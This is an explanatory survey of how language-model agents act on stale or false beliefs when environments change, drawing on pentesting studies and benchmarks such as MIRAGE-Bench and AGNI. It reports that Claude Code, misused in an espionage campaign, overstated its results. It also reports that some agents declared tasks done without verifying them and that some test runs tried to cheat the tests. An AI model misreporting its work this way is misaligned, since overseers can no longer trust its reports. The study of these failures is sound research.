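# Stale-belief failures of language-model agents when the environment changes mid-task

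## What a stale belief is and how an agent comes to hold one

A stale belief is something an agent still treats as true after it has stopped being true. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. With tools attached, they can log in to servers, edit files and run other software, and they may spend hours on one task. During that time, the systems they work on can change because an administrator replaces a password, a server goes down or a colleague moves a folder. An agent that keeps using the old password or folder path is acting on a stale belief. The consequences range from a few wasted minutes to damaged files and reports of work that never happened.

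The reason agents do this is disputed. One view is that adapting to change is a separate ability from being good at tasks. Another is that the failures will fade as models improve. A third is that they result from how developers train models and from the software around them. All three could be partly right, and weighing them requires a fairly precise idea of what it means for a program to believe something.

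### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model itself only reads text and writes text. Everything else falls to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, which runs its actions, keeps its history and sets its limits. (Some developers call it a harness.)

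*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a short description of the machine and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The tool request is the action and the result is the observation. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a final answer.

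Codex normally only appends to the history until it grows so long that the scaffold has to condense it. Until then, each new prompt begins with the previous one, unaltered, so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. Even when the user changes the agent's permissions mid-task, Codex leaves the old permissions message in place and appends a new one.

Suppose an agent logs in to a server in minute three and gets back the line "login succeeded", and in minute forty an administrator cancels the password. When the user changes permissions, the change goes through the scaffold, which can report it to the model. The password change doesn't go through the scaffold, so no correcting message arrives. The old line stays in the history, and the model rereads it every round, along with everything it has since written based on it. Nothing in the text marks the line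 as out of date. It is still an accurate record of what happened in minute three, but the conclusion that the agent can log in now is false.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When a run approaches that limit, many scaffolds replace the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output, according to Anthropic. Compaction can remove the basis for a stale belief or make the belief harder to recognize as stale. The old "login succeeded" line may disappear, but if the summary reads "has access to the server", the model now has a present-tense statement with no record of when or how that was observed. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), the memory systems that developers attach to agents have a similar problem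 because they store conclusions drawn from partial evidence as settled facts, without the uncertainty.

### What "belief" means here

An agent's belief here means whatever its text history and training lead it to act on. If it presents the old password, it believes the password is still valid. Using the word this way does not imply that the agent has an inner life, and it lets researchers count the behaviour. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which the working commands change, counts "stale calls", which are attempts to use a command that the change has made invalid.

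An agent's behaviour doesn't always show what it believes, though. It might retry a dead server because it believes the server is running, or because its instructions tell it to keep trying. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: misjudging the situation, wanting the wrong outcome, and acting inconsistently with the available information. Its experiments use a small grid puzzle to compare the model's beliefs, estimated from its internal activations, with its subsequent actions.

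Researchers can also test what a model believes by asking it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, added a yes-or-no question to the history (such as "is the key in the box?") and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no", correcting for any bias introduced by the question itself. They used 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked something it had just observed in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The wrong beliefs concerned the results of the agent's own actions, as nobody altered the game from outside. Before acting, the model favoured neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, it strongly favoured a wrong answer, and seeing the result shifted it only slightly, so it still favoured the wrong answer. The researchers call this belief inertia. Because they selected cases in which the agent had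 overlooked an observation, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an expectation can persist despite contrary evidence in the prompt.

### Hidden states and updated beliefs

The partially observable Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is its classic treatment. The world is in some state *s*, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action *a*, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation *o* that depends on the new state but does not fully reveal it.

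For a software agent, the hidden state is the state of its environment, such as which machines respond, which passwords work, and what the files contain. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company's digital workspace, with millions of documents plus service settings and logs. That is far too much to fit in a context window, even if the agent had permission to read it all. The agent also can't be sure what its own actions did. In an example from *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a network delay or system error leaves them on.

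The mathematical agent copes by holding a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and by revising it after each observation:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\,\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{P(o_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t)}$$

The sum is a prediction that carries the old belief forward and allows for change, since *T* is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′*. *Z* is the probability of the observation if *s′* is the true state, so it gives more weight to states that explain the observation well. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

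The prediction term matters most for staleness because it weakens a belief over time even when no new information arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a password has a 1% chance of being cancelled in any given hour. An agent that logged in at noon should be 99% sure of the password at one o'clock and about 79% sure by noon the next day, but the line "login succeeded" stays the same.

A language model might do this calculation implicitly as it reads its history, but nothing guarantees it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that a model choosing actions from its raw history is not necessarily acting on a belief in the mathematical sense. According to *PABU* (2026), nobody knows the true *T* of a real environment or the best way to reduce a history to a belief, so standard agents condition on the whole growing prompt. The formula is best treated as a standard for how much a piece of evidence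 should change an agent's belief.

### Beliefs that expired and beliefs that were never true

A false belief is stale only if it was true when the agent formed it. Suppose an agent sends a database a query that names a column the database lacks. The agent may have read the table layout an hour ago, before someone renamed the column, in which case its belief is stale. Or it may never have looked, and assumed that every table records a creation date because most tables do. The error message is the same in both cases. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, use nearly these examples to distinguish environment failures from false assumptions in their classification of why agents fail on long tasks. Their environment category is broader than stale belief, because it also includes an agent that overlooks a "permission denied" message and proceeds as if its command had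 worked, a belief that was false from the start.

A mid-task change happens after the agent has begun and has relied on the earlier state. A pre-task change happens before the run starts, so it contradicts what the agent expects from training, but nothing the agent has observed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made pre-task changes in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took computer tasks that a capable model could already solve, found an assumption behind a successful solution, such as a folder being writable, and broke that assumption before a new run without telling the agent. The agent in the new run had never seen the folder accept a file, so strictly speaking it held a false assumption rather than a stale belief.

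Many studies that describe their environments as changing or "dynamic" test only this, and it is unclear how far their results apply to mid-task changes. After a mid-task change, the agent's history contains real evidence for the old state, which conflicts with the new evidence. That might make the change harder to accept, but it might also make it easier to spot, since the agent can compare the old state with the new one.

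### Four ways to act on a stale belief

The simplest failure is reusing a revoked credential, such as a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Revocation makes a credential invalid, and rotation replaces it with a new one. The agent keeps using the old credential, sometimes even when it could easily get the replacement.

Looping on dead hosts is the equivalent for machines. The agent keeps sending requests to a host (a computer on a network) that no longer answers. Singh and colleagues count a superficially different request as a retry if it keeps the failed assumption, so an agent that lengthens its waiting time or rewords its command is still looping if every version depends on the dead machine.

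An agent that logged in earlier can also assume, without checking, that it still has access. It then plans and reports as though the session were still open. If the session has ended, the agent may not get an error until much later, or at all, because it may not use the credential again until then, or ever.

An agent misreads an error when it sees evidence of a change but assigns it the wrong cause, and this often causes the other failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a cloud synchronisation program renames and moves folders while an agent is reorganising files. The agent gets "file not found" errors, takes them for a temporary glitch and continues with the old folder layout, putting files in the wrong places across the workspace. Similarly, an agent that takes "access denied" for a glitch will keep using a password that no longer works.

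### Five steps of recovery

Recovering from a change takes several steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. The first four steps below follow the stages Singh and colleagues used to label agent runs.

1. Meet the evidence. Some output has to reach the agent that points to the change. A generic error that would fit any number of causes does not count.
2. Notice it. The agent treats the output as unexpected, or as inconsistent with what it had assumed.
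3. Diagnose the cause. The agent identifies the changed condition well enough to act on it. Restating the symptom is not a diagnosis.
4. Revise the plan. The agent adopts a method that gets past the obstacle and still does the original task. Trying a different command is not enough if that fails too.
5. Verify the result. The agent checks the outcome against what the task asked for.

An agent can fail even at the first step, which is to encounter the evidence. In one of the altered tasks, the researchers had stored log files in a different text encoding, so a search for the word "error" returned zero matches and no warning. An agent sees the evidence in that task only if it finds the zero suspicious and looks at the file itself.

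In two runs of another altered task, GPT-OSS-120B repaired a broken package installer and found that it still could not install anything, but the model diagnosed the cause in only one of them. In that run, it inspected the installer's settings and found the restriction that the researchers had planted. In the other, it blamed a version mismatch without checking and declared the job done.

Singh and colleagues make a solved task the last stage of their scheme and treat verification as a type of action that may occur along the way. Verification deserves its own step because an agent can finish without it and still look successful. In one run, GPT-5.5, a stronger model, built an application, confirmed that the file existed and stopped. A planted setting kept the application from starting, and the run failed all ten tests.

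### A worked example: the backup agent

Suppose an agent uses an access token to copy a company's files to a storage service every night. Tonight the first uploads succeed, then one fails with the message "request failed". Either someone has revoked the token or the service has a temporary outage. The numbers that follow are invented.

After this first failure the agent puts revocation at 0.2 and an outage at 0.8. If the token is dead, every retry will fail. During an outage each retry fails half the time. The cause stays the same while the agent retries, so the prediction term in the formula changes nothing, and the probability of revocation after *n* more failures is

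$$P(\text{revoked}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{\,n}}$$

For one more failure this gives 0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.33.

| Further failures | Probability of revocation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.89 |

Retrying a few times is reasonable at first, because an outage is the more likely cause and a single success would rule out revocation. But after five further failures there is still about one chance in nine that the token is fine. The formula also overstates how much retries reveal, because it treats attempts as independent, and attempts made seconds apart in the same outage tend to fail together. If an outage blocked every request, a failed retry would be equally likely under both causes, and the agent's probability of revocation would stay at 0.2 however often it tried.

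Suppose the service also has an account page, hosted separately from the storage, that lists active tokens. If the page is always right, a missing token rules out the outage explanation and raises the probability of revocation from 0.2 to 1, while a listed token lowers it to 0. If the page is right 95% of the time in either case, a missing token raises the probability to 0.83, slightly more than four failed retries would, and a listed token lowers it to about 0.01, which no number of failed retries could do. The check is more informative than a retry because its result depends on which cause is true, whereas an upload is likely to fail under either.

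*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), which has agents query their environment to correct beliefs that go out of date during a long task, notes that each query uses up a chance to make progress on the task. An agent that confirmed its token before every upload would therefore be slow. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets a sensible limit: its system runs an experiment only when the outcome could change a decision. Checking the token could change the decision here, because the agent should wait and try again later if there is an outage, but stop and ask the owner for a new token if the old one was revoked. Once the new token arrives, the agent still has to confirm that all of tonight's files are on the storage service, including the one whose upload failed first.

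## The four failures as seen in recorded agent runs

In the backup agent example, we know in advance that either someone revoked the token or the service is down. Real logs contain the agent's commands and the replies, but a researcher reading them often can't tell whether the environment changed or the agent was wrong from the start. This is a serious problem because all four failures can also occur in an environment that never changes.

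Much of the record comes from penetration testing, where security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tester collects passwords, moves from machine to machine and is often denied access, so an agent doing the same job has many chances to be wrong about credentials and hosts.

### Reused credentials

A clear example of this failure would be a log in which a password works, someone cancels it, and the agent tries it again. A study that used credentials as traps for agents carrying out attacks found such retries. Ordinary penetration-testing experiments provide little evidence about this failure because nobody deliberately cancels a password while the agent is running.

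Some recorded runs do contain a locked account. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) gave an agent a practice copy of a company network. The network ran on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines, and software imitated the activity of employees. The agent used two OpenAI models. The planner, o1, kept a written plan and picked the next task, and the executor, GPT-4o, wrote the commands for it. In each of six two-hour runs, the agent got hold of at least one working account.

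Networks like this can lock an account after too many wrong passwords, so the agent's own guesses can change the environment mid-task. When the planner detected a lockout, it commonly added a note to the plan to retry that account later, which is a sensible response. However, the agent's instructions told it to avoid lockouts, so it had a reason to look for them. Happe and Cito don't count how many lockouts it detected or missed.

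### Assumed access

In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent on three practice machines that their provider rates as easy. A planner handed tasks to specialised workers, which ran commands through a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. The workers sometimes assumed that their shell was already running on the target machine, although the agent had not yet broken in. They then tried to survey the target's operating system or find the file that proves a successful break-in.

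This mistake is hard for an agent to discover because a command typed into the wrong shell usually still runs without an error and returns accurate information about the wrong computer.

The workers in these runs made a false assumption rather than holding a stale belief, because the access they assumed had never existed. Henke reset each machine to a clean state before every attempt. He says this happened "sometimes" but gives no count. The weak point was probably the handover between models, and Henke suggests better summaries of what earlier agents did and of each shell's state. On rare occasions, a worker also crashed or reached its 100-step limit, and later agents received none of its observations.

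A better-known case appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The model also frequently overstated its findings, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the human operators had to check its results.

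The report doesn't support classifying this episode as a case of revoked credentials. A credential might fail because the model made it up, because it was real but never opened that system, or because it once worked and someone had since cancelled it. Only in the last case would the model hold a stale belief. Anthropic treats the episode as hallucination, the usual word for a model stating things that have no basis in what it has seen, and mentions neither a revocation nor a count. Credentials could have gone stale, since Claude kept files of the ones it had collected and resumed work over several days, which is long enough for a target to change a password. It is unknown whether any target did so during the operation, and whether Claude then tried the old password.

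### Misread errors

The Active Directory runs offer the best evidence on how an error can mislead an agent, because an average of 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid, with a range of 27.5% to 45.7% across runs. The agent still succeeded because it repaired many of its own mistakes. In one recurring case, GPT-4o used the wrong option for a directory search tool. That option happened to print the tool's help page, and the model read it and corrected the command.

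However, whether an agent can repair a failed command depends on the error message. Happe and Cito separate errors that a tool detects at once, such as a missing setting, from errors that it accepts at first but that cause a failure later. The second kind often appears as a network error. They report that many security tools also return a "network connection error" for an invalid credential, and that such messages prevent the agent from repairing its command.

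To log in over a network, a program first has to reach the other machine and then prove who is asking. If it uses the same message for a failure at either step, the reader can't tell which step failed. And someone who reads "network error" will think of a machine that is switched off or a wrong address before thinking of a password.

The belief formula from the previous section makes the size of this effect visible. Write *e* for the network error. The odds of a dead credential against a dead host, after the error, are

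$$\frac{P(\text{dead credential}\mid e)}{P(\text{dead host}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{dead credential})}{P(\text{dead host})}\times\frac{P(e\mid \text{dead credential})}{P(e\mid \text{dead host})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dead host and a dead credential are equally likely before the agent sees the error, and that this tool returns a network error for 95% of dead hosts and 90% of dead credentials. After a network error, the probability of a dead credential is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, barely different from the initial 50%.

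But an agent that has mostly read about tools that normally answer "access denied" to a dead credential might expect a network error in that case only 2% of the time. The odds of a dead credential against a dead host are then 0.02 to 0.95, and the probability of a dead credential falls to about 2%. If the agent retries, gets the same message and counts it as fresh evidence, it favours a dead host by more than 2,000 to one. The agent is wrong about what the tool's messages mean, though its arithmetic is correct and it has overlooked nothing, and every retry makes it more confident.

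An agent in this position will check the address, wait for the machine to come back or look for another route to it. None of this will produce a working password. Sending a request that requires no login would be more useful, because a reply would show that the host is up. Happe and Cito don't follow a run from the misleading message to these attempts, so the agent's response here is inferred from the message's wording. Their runs also involved no planned revocation, and many of the credentials that failed were guesses that had never been valid. But a tool that reports a wrong password as a network error would report a revoked one in the same way.

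Timeouts can be just as ambiguous. Some programs in the experiment waited for someone to type a password when the agent started them without one. After ten minutes, the scaffold ended the command and reported a timeout, which is also what an agent might see if the other machine had died.

In other cases the agent ignores a clear message. The agent that overlooks "permission denied" in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by Wang and colleagues, believes a change took place when it didn't, which is the reverse of a stale belief. The paper's agent with an outdated database layout may get no message. Some of its queries fail, but others run and return wrong results without giving the agent a reason to look again. Both cases come from a table of representative examples, and the paper doesn't report how many of its runs looked like either one.

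An agent can also misread empty output. In another of their examples, an agent saves a list of files to disk. The command prints nothing because its output went into the file, but the agent concludes that there are no files and answers "0".

### Loops and lost context

In the simplest loop in these studies, an agent with several shopping questions to answer tries to open a home page and gets a browser error. It reasonably suggests that the server might not be running or that the address might be wrong, but tests neither explanation. It requests the same page again, gets the same error, makes much the same remark and requests the page a third time. Wang and colleagues say they built their short web examples around failure patterns from earlier analyses, so this one may be a reconstruction rather than a raw log. The page never loads in the example, so the agent has no earlier success on which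 to base a stale belief.

Loops can be expensive. Henke spent about $96 on ten runs of AutoPentest. A single run accounted for $41, mainly because a worker kept repeating commands after failing at its task instead of reporting back to the planner. Each repetition made the history longer, and the provider charges for the whole history every time the model reads it.

The Active Directory agent's planner got stuck issuing the same task over and over, for example more than five times in a row. Happe and Cito call this "going down the rabbit hole", a phrase borrowed from testers, and found at least one such episode in each of the six runs. The planner kept returning, for instance, to passwords that were too strong to crack and to an encrypted password that the executor could not decode. It had other options, with an average of 6.5 promising leads still open when time ran out. The agent looped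 because the tasks were too hard and it was slow to give up on them. Again, no host had died and no credential had expired.

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) compared six systems on penetration-testing tasks. Three were single models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini), and three were scaffolds that divide the work between several components. Some systems kept issuing malformed commands even when the replies contained the information needed to correct them. The Active Directory agent, by contrast, failed because the message it received was poor. The systems also reissued commands they had already completed, as though they had no record of the outcome.

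The researchers attribute 68% of the looping and repetition to instructions that lacked a clear stopping condition, 22% to components that didn't share information, and 10% to a tendency to repeat "safe" steps. If those figures are right, most of the loops had little to do with beliefs about the environment. An agent without a stopping condition may repeat a command even when it knows the command fails. The paper doesn't count errors that survived corrective feedback, and its tasks didn't include a planned change of credentials or hosts.

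Tasks that required intercepting traffic between other machines did depend on live conditions, because the agent had to react to events as they happened. All six systems failed every one of these tasks, partly because they could not respond quickly enough. The models also relied on network settings that the test machines didn't have, so those beliefs were wrong from the start.

An older explanation for loops is that the agent forgets. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice targets, divided into 182 sub-tasks. A person carried out each command the model proposed and gave it the result. The models handled many single steps well, but as the conversation grew, they lost track of earlier discoveries and concentrated on their most recent steps.

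This is almost the opposite of a stale belief, because these models gave old observations too little weight rather than too much. Both problems can produce the same log, in which an agent retries a method that has already failed. The agent may retry because it remembers that the method used to work or because it has forgotten that the method stopped working.

In response, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which keeps the state of the test in a written outline called a task tree. It completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. Such written plans have since become common, and models have become better at using long histories. In the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, limited memory caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. According to Anthropic, Claude kept track of its work in the espionage campaign across sessions that spanned several days.

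Forgetting is therefore a weaker explanation for loops than it was in 2023, though forgetting still occurs. Happe and Cito gave their agent the same kind of task tree, and it still got stuck on an unproductive path in every run. Their scaffold also reintroduced some forgetting by clearing the executor's history after every task, so the executor had to relearn how to use the same tools each time. Sometimes the planner assigned it a captured password record to crack without including the record, and the executor would search the disk for a copy or try to capture the record again.

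### Which evidence the agents disregarded

A classification by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, helps to sort these cases. They call an action unfaithful if it conflicts with something in the agent's own prompt, and they distinguish three things that it can conflict with:

- the task instructions, as when an agent pursues a goal that nobody set
- the interaction history, as when it repeats a step that it has already completed
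- the current observation of the environment, as when it clicks a button that isn't there.

Their leading example concerns an office agent that has to notify two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. It writes to Mike and then tries to open the chat with Mark, but the click doesn't work. The screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent assumes that it has moved on and sends Mark's details to Mike. (Wang and colleagues' table of examples has an agent that confuses two profiles with the same names, so this is probably one incident that appears in two papers.)

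The table below applies the scheme to the other cases. The last column shows whether a change in the environment made a true belief false.

| Case | What the action conflicts with | Change of state? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker assumes its shell is on the target | History | No |
| Claude claims credentials that don't work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agent treats a rejected login as a network fault | Nothing in the prompt | No |
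| Agent ignores "permission denied" | Observation | No |
| Agent queries a database from an old layout | Possibly nothing in the prompt | Yes |
| Agent reopens an unreachable page | History and observation | No |
| Agent writes to the wrong colleague | Observation | No |

The two cases in which the agent's action contradicts nothing in its prompt are hard to fit into the scheme, and they are also the closest to stale belief. An agent that uses an old database layout is faithful to its history, because the layout was correct when the agent checked it. If no error has appeared yet, the agent is also faithful to its observations. Its action is wrong only because the layout has since changed, which the prompt doesn't show. The agent that gets a network error when the real problem is a bad password is in a similar position, because the observation itself is misleading.

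Zhang and colleagues deliberately limited their test to moments when the prompt contained enough information for a correct decision. The test therefore catches an agent that keeps an old belief after good evidence against it has arrived, but not one that should have looked for evidence and didn't.

They ran agents in six existing test environments, including websites, office software and programming tasks, and looked for moments when agents tend to go wrong. They froze the prompt at each such moment and had a model produce more test cases by rewriting parts of the frozen text. Then they gave the same frozen prompts to about a dozen models, asked each for its next action, and had another model, o4-mini, judge the answers. In a check on 160 samples, o4-mini's scores matched human reviewers' scores about 76% of the time.

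Three of their settings are relevant to these failures. In the first, the environment doesn't respond to an action as the agent expected. In the second, the history contains repeated actions that the agent should recognise and abandon. In the third, the history contains actions that the environment has explicitly marked as errors. The figures are the shares of answers that the judge scored as clearly unfaithful.

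| Setting | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment didn't respond as expected | 20.5% | 38.5% | 56.4% |
| Repeated actions in the history | 32.5% | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Explicit errors in the history | 18.5% | 31.1% | 37.1% |

All three models did best when the history contained explicit errors, although Claude's margin over the first setting is small. This fits the observation from the Active Directory runs that a clear message makes repair more likely. The comparison is rough because each setting uses different tasks. It also provides little evidence about mid-task changes, because the usual problem in the first setting is that the agent expected a change that did not occur, as with the failed click.

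### Why these cases don't give a rate

The failure rates in MIRAGE-Bench apply to moments that the researchers picked because agents tend to fail there. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such moments arise in ordinary work, so its rates alone can't show how often agents would fail there. GPT-4o, for example, went wrong in 38.5% of the cases where the environment hadn't responded as expected. That would mean about one such failure in 260 steps if an agent met one of these cases every 100 steps, or one in 2,600 if it met one every 1,000.

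Wang and colleagues come closer to a count, because they ran whole tasks and classified all the failures. For the web and operating-system domains, they took tasks that GPT-5-mini could reliably solve and lengthened them by adding steps or joining several together. The other two domains were database queries and simulated robot arms. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, although the caption of one chart with the same totals names two older models. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language model read the failed runs and sorted them into seven categories, including planning errors, memory limits and environment failures.

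Environment failures made up 17.3% of the failed runs on operating-system tasks and 11.3% on web tasks. The models differed much more than the domains did. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's 850 failed runs, or about 276. The domain percentages imply a total of about 288 environment failures, so GPT-5-mini had around a dozen in roughly a thousand failed runs on the same kinds of task.

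This gap doesn't show that Claude is far more prone to stale beliefs. The figures are shares of failures, so a model that rarely fails for lack of memory will have a larger share of everything else. That can't explain a gap this wide, though, and the paper suggests only that Claude is more sensitive to feedback from the environment. The category is also much broader than stale belief, and the paper doesn't break it down. In one of its operating-system examples, the agent asks for a list of files, then for the name of the current folder, then for a single test word to be printed back, and the shell returns nothing each time. The agent is sensibly investigating a broken environment. A judge could fairly call the run an environment failure, but it shows no sign of a stale belief.

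The sorting is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked it on 40 failed runs, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's labels agreed with one human expert's at 0.84, while two human experts agreed with each other at only 0.61. The model had evidently learned to label much as that one expert did, and a different expert might have put different failures in the "environment" category.

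The penetration-testing reports mostly describe what went wrong. If an agent finds that a password no longer works and asks for a new one, there is little to report. Researchers did record an agent coping with lockouts in the Active Directory runs, which is rare, but they didn't count the lockouts. Without a record of the successes, we can't calculate a failure rate. Even a careful rate from 2025 would describe older agents, because stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

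To calculate a usable failure rate, researchers would need to know how many times the environment changed after an agent had come to rely on it, how often the agent then received evidence of the change, and what it did next. Logs of ordinary runs rarely show how many such changes occurred, but researchers can get this number by making the changes themselves.

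## The view that adapting to change is a separate ability from doing tasks

Several teams have tested agents by changing the environment themselves, so they know exactly what changed and can compare the same task with and without the change. They agree that scores on unchanged tasks overstate how well agents cope once something changes, and some also treat adapting as a separate ability.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) make this argument most directly in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. They expect specialised agents to succeed soon at many well-defined tasks, and they see the remaining challenge as "not just solving tasks, but adapting while solving". An agent could be good at solving tasks but poor at adapting, because it can complete a familiar task by repeating a method that usually works. When the method fails for an unfamiliar reason, the agent has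 to work out which of its assumptions is wrong, and knowing the usual methods is little help with that.

Two models that do equally well on unchanged tasks can do very differently on changed ones if adapting to change is a separate ability. If adapting is just part of being good at tasks, the model that does better before the change should also do better after it.

### How AGNI finds an assumption and breaks it

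Singh and colleagues generate their altered tasks with an automated pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). AGNI starts from solutions that worked, because tasks that an agent does through a shell can be solved in many ways, and a change that breaks one solution may leave another untouched. For the same reason, these tasks are poorly suited to the usual method, in which test designers pick a type of disruption in advance, such as a missing tool, and apply it across their tasks. GPT-5.5 performs every step in the pipeline, from solving the tasks to designing the changes and checking the results.

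In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. AGNI processes a task like this in seven steps.

1. Find a working solution. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. List the assumptions. GPT-5.5 reads the eight runs and a reference solution, and writes down what they took for granted. These assumptions can concern what the agent will see, which tools it has, what the system permits or how the system responds. The server runs relied on a standard command that keeps a program going in the background.
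3. Propose changes. For each relevant kind of assumption, GPT-5.5 suggests five changes that would break it. AGNI removes near-duplicates and changes that look hard to build or unlikely to matter.
4. Build the change. GPT-5.5 alters the environment and writes a new reference solution for it. In the server task, it placed a substitute in front of the standard command, and the substitute refuses to launch the server. Starting the server directly still works. The instructions and the tests stay as they were.
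5. Run both reference solutions. The new one has to pass and the old one has to fail.
6. Attempt the changed task. GPT-5.5 tries it eight times without knowing about the change, and at least one attempt has to pass.
7. Read the attempts. AGNI rejects the task if any run passed without adapting, or if any run tried to cheat the tests.

A model that can adapt to a change doesn't always do so. In two runs of the server task, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, had its launch fail with the message "Operation not permitted". In one run, it read the launch log, identified the background command as the obstacle, started the server without it, checked that the server responded and passed all three tests. In the other, it kept trying to launch the server with the same command and failed all three tests.

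### Scores on the original and changed tasks

Singh and colleagues drew 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three existing collections: Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. They ran seven models five times on each version and measured the adaptation gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

where *P*<sub>base</sub> is a model's pass@1 on the original tasks and *P*<sub>novel</sub> its pass@1 on the changed ones. Each cell below gives the original score, then the changed one, in percent.

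| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
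| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection. The best evidence for a separate ability is the comparison between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi on the original tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but much lower on the changed ones (61.9% to 74.7%). A model with a higher original score can fall further, so it is fairer to compare the drops as a share of that score. GPT-5.4-mini lost 32.6 points, or 34% of its original score, while Kimi lost 18.0 points, or 19%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the two models again had similar original scores, and GPT-5.4-mini lost 39% of its score while Kimi lost 17%.

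DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results also fit the view. With its reasoning switched off, it matched GPT-5.5 on the changed Endless Terminals tasks, even though GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and scored eight points higher on the original tasks. Singh and colleagues also found that further training of small models on ordinary tasks raised their scores on both the original and changed tasks but didn't narrow the gap between the two scores.

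The rest of the table gives the view less support. On TB-Lite, the seven models rank in exactly the same order before and after the change. On Terminal-Bench 2, the order changes only because GPT-5.4-mini drops from second to fourth. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the table, is 0.79 for Endless Terminals, 1 for TB-Lite and 0.89 for Terminal-Bench 2, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. These figures are rough because there are only seven models, but they show that a model's skill at ordinary tasks is a good guide to how it will rank after a change. Adapting is therefore at most partly a separate ability.

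### How far the gap measures adaptation

All of AGNI's changes happen before the task starts. We can't infer from a 30-point gap on them how large the gap would be if, for example, the agent in the server task had seen the background command work ten minutes earlier.

AGNI keeps a change only if it defeats the old solution, but most changes to a computer don't affect the task at hand, so the scores also aren't failure rates for ordinary work. If one task in 50 ran into a change like AGNI's, GPT-5.4-mini's score on Endless Terminals would fall from 94.5% to about 93.8%. If one in five did, it would fall to about 88%. Singh and colleagues don't claim to know the real frequency, and they say their failure rates apply only to their simple, curated tests.

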